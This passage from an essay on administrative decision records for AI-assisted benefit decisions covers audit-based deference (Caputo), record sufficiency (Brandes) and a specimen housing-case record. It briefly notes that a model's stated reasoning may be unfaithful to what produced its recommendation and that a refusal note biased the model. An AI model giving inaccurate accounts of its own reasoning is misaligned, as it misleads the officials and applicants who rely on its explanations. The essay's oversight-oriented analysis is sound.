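The dossier would also help when the agency updates its model. Changing a model can amount to amending the rule it applies, and Caputo would require a legal process when the change is material. To check whether a change is material, the housing office could run 1,000 old files through both versions, several times each. If the new version usually refuses 60 families whom the old one usually approved, applicants face a different rule in practice, even though the text of the scheme is unchanged.

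Courts would then defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems for quality, fairness and accuracy. Caputo's example is a model of how pollution spreads through the air. A judge can't tell whether its settings are appropriate, but can check whether the agency validated the model, tested it and monitored it over time. Specialist auditors would check that the system behaves as the agency claims.

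Audits suit the evidence about language models quite well, because many of the models' biases show up only across large numbers of files. One objection is that audits add paperwork without explaining any single case. Caputo himself complains that revising one number in an air-quality standard took three years and produced a 200-page preamble, but he expects audits to be less burdensome because an agency can reuse one evaluation for many decisions.

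That is a reasonable answer about cost, but it does not address the other half of the objection. If an audit found that the model followed the scheme's rules in 98% of 10,000 files, the applicant still could not tell whether hers was one of the other 200. A court that deferred to the audit might uphold a refusal that was based on the note.

The dossier could still help her decide what to ask for. Once she knows that notes about earlier refusals affect the model, she can ask the office to rerun her file without the note. A court could also defer only on factors that the audit had covered and found no problem with. The prospect of deference would then give agencies a reason to look for awkward results.

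Caputo still supports individual explanations, and thinks models could replace boilerplate refusal letters with specific ones at much lower cost than human writers. His sample letter tells a disability claimant that her medical evidence did not rule out sedentary work, which jobs she could still do, and what evidence might help on appeal. She could use this information even if it did not record the model's calculations. He adds that such a letter should give the actual reasons for the decision. If a model's reasons are as unreadable as he believes, the agency can be confident that the letter does this only when the reasons come from another source, such as an officer's own findings or a written rule that a program applied.

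### A complete record can be false

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out what the record of a single decision must contain for later readers to use it. It says the record should be true, and that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far it extends, work it out again and challenge it. If nobody can work the decision out again, for example because it depended on personal judgment, the record should explain why. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, including who decided, on what material, under which rule, and where someone can challenge the result.

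Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse.

| Property | Question in the housing case | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Are the required entries present, filled in and consistent with each other? | Run a software check |
| Adequacy | Are the entries specific enough to explain, limit, repeat and challenge the refusal? | Have somebody read them |
| Fidelity | Did the officer really check the payslips and refuse on income? | Compare the record with something outside it |
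| Merits | Was the refusal right? | Review the facts and the rules |

A record is sufficient if it is adequate and faithful. The decision can still be wrong, in which case a good record helps someone find the mistake.

Brandes tested what software can catch by writing three invented records and making 164 defective copies, each with one fault. Of these, 51 lacked a required section, 60 had an empty answer, 23 lacked a field needed for that type of decision, and 30 had inconsistent parts, such as a rule that relied on evidence missing from the record. A standard format check caught all 51 copies with a missing section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answered the ten questions were empty.

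Three more checks caught the remaining faults. That result is weak evidence about real records, because Brandes designed both the checks and the faults. Two other invented records are more informative, because they passed every check.

One record, about a disputed label in a dataset, was false. One annotator and a model had disagreed with the majority, but Brandes rewrote their dissent as agreement and described the decision as unanimous. Nothing in the record showed the change. Any procedure that reads only the record must give the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form, so someone would have to compare the record with a log that the decider did not write to detect the change.

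The other record was true, but the system had misapplied its rule. No general check detected the mistake, although a careful reader could find it by applying the rule to the evidence listed in the record. A similar mistake in the housing office would be counting a payslip twice. If an officer instead wrote "I added up the payslips" without opening them, the record would be false, and rereading it would not reveal that.

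Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content, as EU law requires. Of these, 18, or 24 on a stricter reading, had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts it relied on with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model did the first coding, which Brandes then checked. But an agency should expect similar results if it only adds a compulsory "reasons" box to its software.

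When a decision involves a model, Brandes would file the model's output with the evidence and separately record who adopted it and under which rule. This helps keep the record true even if the model's explanation is unfaithful. The housing office can accurately write "The model wrote that the income was above the limit", whatever influenced the recommendation. It should not write "The model recommended refusal because the income was above the limit" without testing that claim, because it may be false.

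### A specimen record for the housing case

The specimen below is invented. In it, the provider supplies only a summary of the reasoning, the scheme gives the officer no discretion, and the office reran the file after the applicant appealed.

| Item | Entry | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| File, as the model received it | Form, twelve payslips, tenancy agreement and notes, including "refused last year" | What could have influenced the recommendation |
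| Instructions | Full prompt and the version of the scheme's rules | What the office asked for, and whether it told the model to leave anything out |
| System | Model version, settings, date and time (4 March, 10:02) | Which model to rerun, and how |
| Log of runs | One run before the decision | That nobody kept rerunning the file until the model recommended refusal |
| Reasoning text | Provider's summary in five steps; raw chain unavailable; 1,900 reasoning tokens | What the officer could read and which facts she should check; only weak evidence of what produced the recommendation |
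| Recommendation | Refuse | What the model recommended |
| Officer's calculation | Payslips total 25,800; limit is 25,000 | That the rules support a refusal |
| Access log, which the officer cannot edit | Payslips opened at 10:05; decision signed at 10:14 | That she opened the documents and had time to check them |
| Adoption | "I refuse the benefit because the household's income is above the limit", with her name and authority | The agency's stated reason, and who answers for it |
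| Letter | The income ground, both figures and how to appeal | What the office told the applicant |
| Reruns, 2 April | 19 refusals in 20 runs with the note; 4 in 20 without it | That the note strongly influenced the model on this file; no evidence about the officer |
| Dossier | Adding the note changed the result in 36 of 200 files | How the model behaves in general |

The office reran the model after the decision, so the reruns cannot supply a new ground for it, but they are evidence of how the model behaves. An office would not have the resources for 40 runs and an officer's attention on every file, but it could do this for appeals and a random sample of other cases.

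The reruns also require the same version of the model. The Federal Records Act is unlikely to help, because the National Archives does not normally treat off-the-shelf commercial software as a federal record. Even if the office kept every document in the table, the provider could retire the model. The office would need either a contract requiring the provider to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can appeal, or its own copy of an open-weight model.

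In this record, the officer's reasons differed from the model's. The officer's calculation is correct and the scheme required a refusal, so the decision would probably survive the appeal. But the office now knows that notes about earlier refusals affect its model's output. It should reopen other cases that contained such a note, starting with those where the access log shows that an officer signed without opening the payslips.
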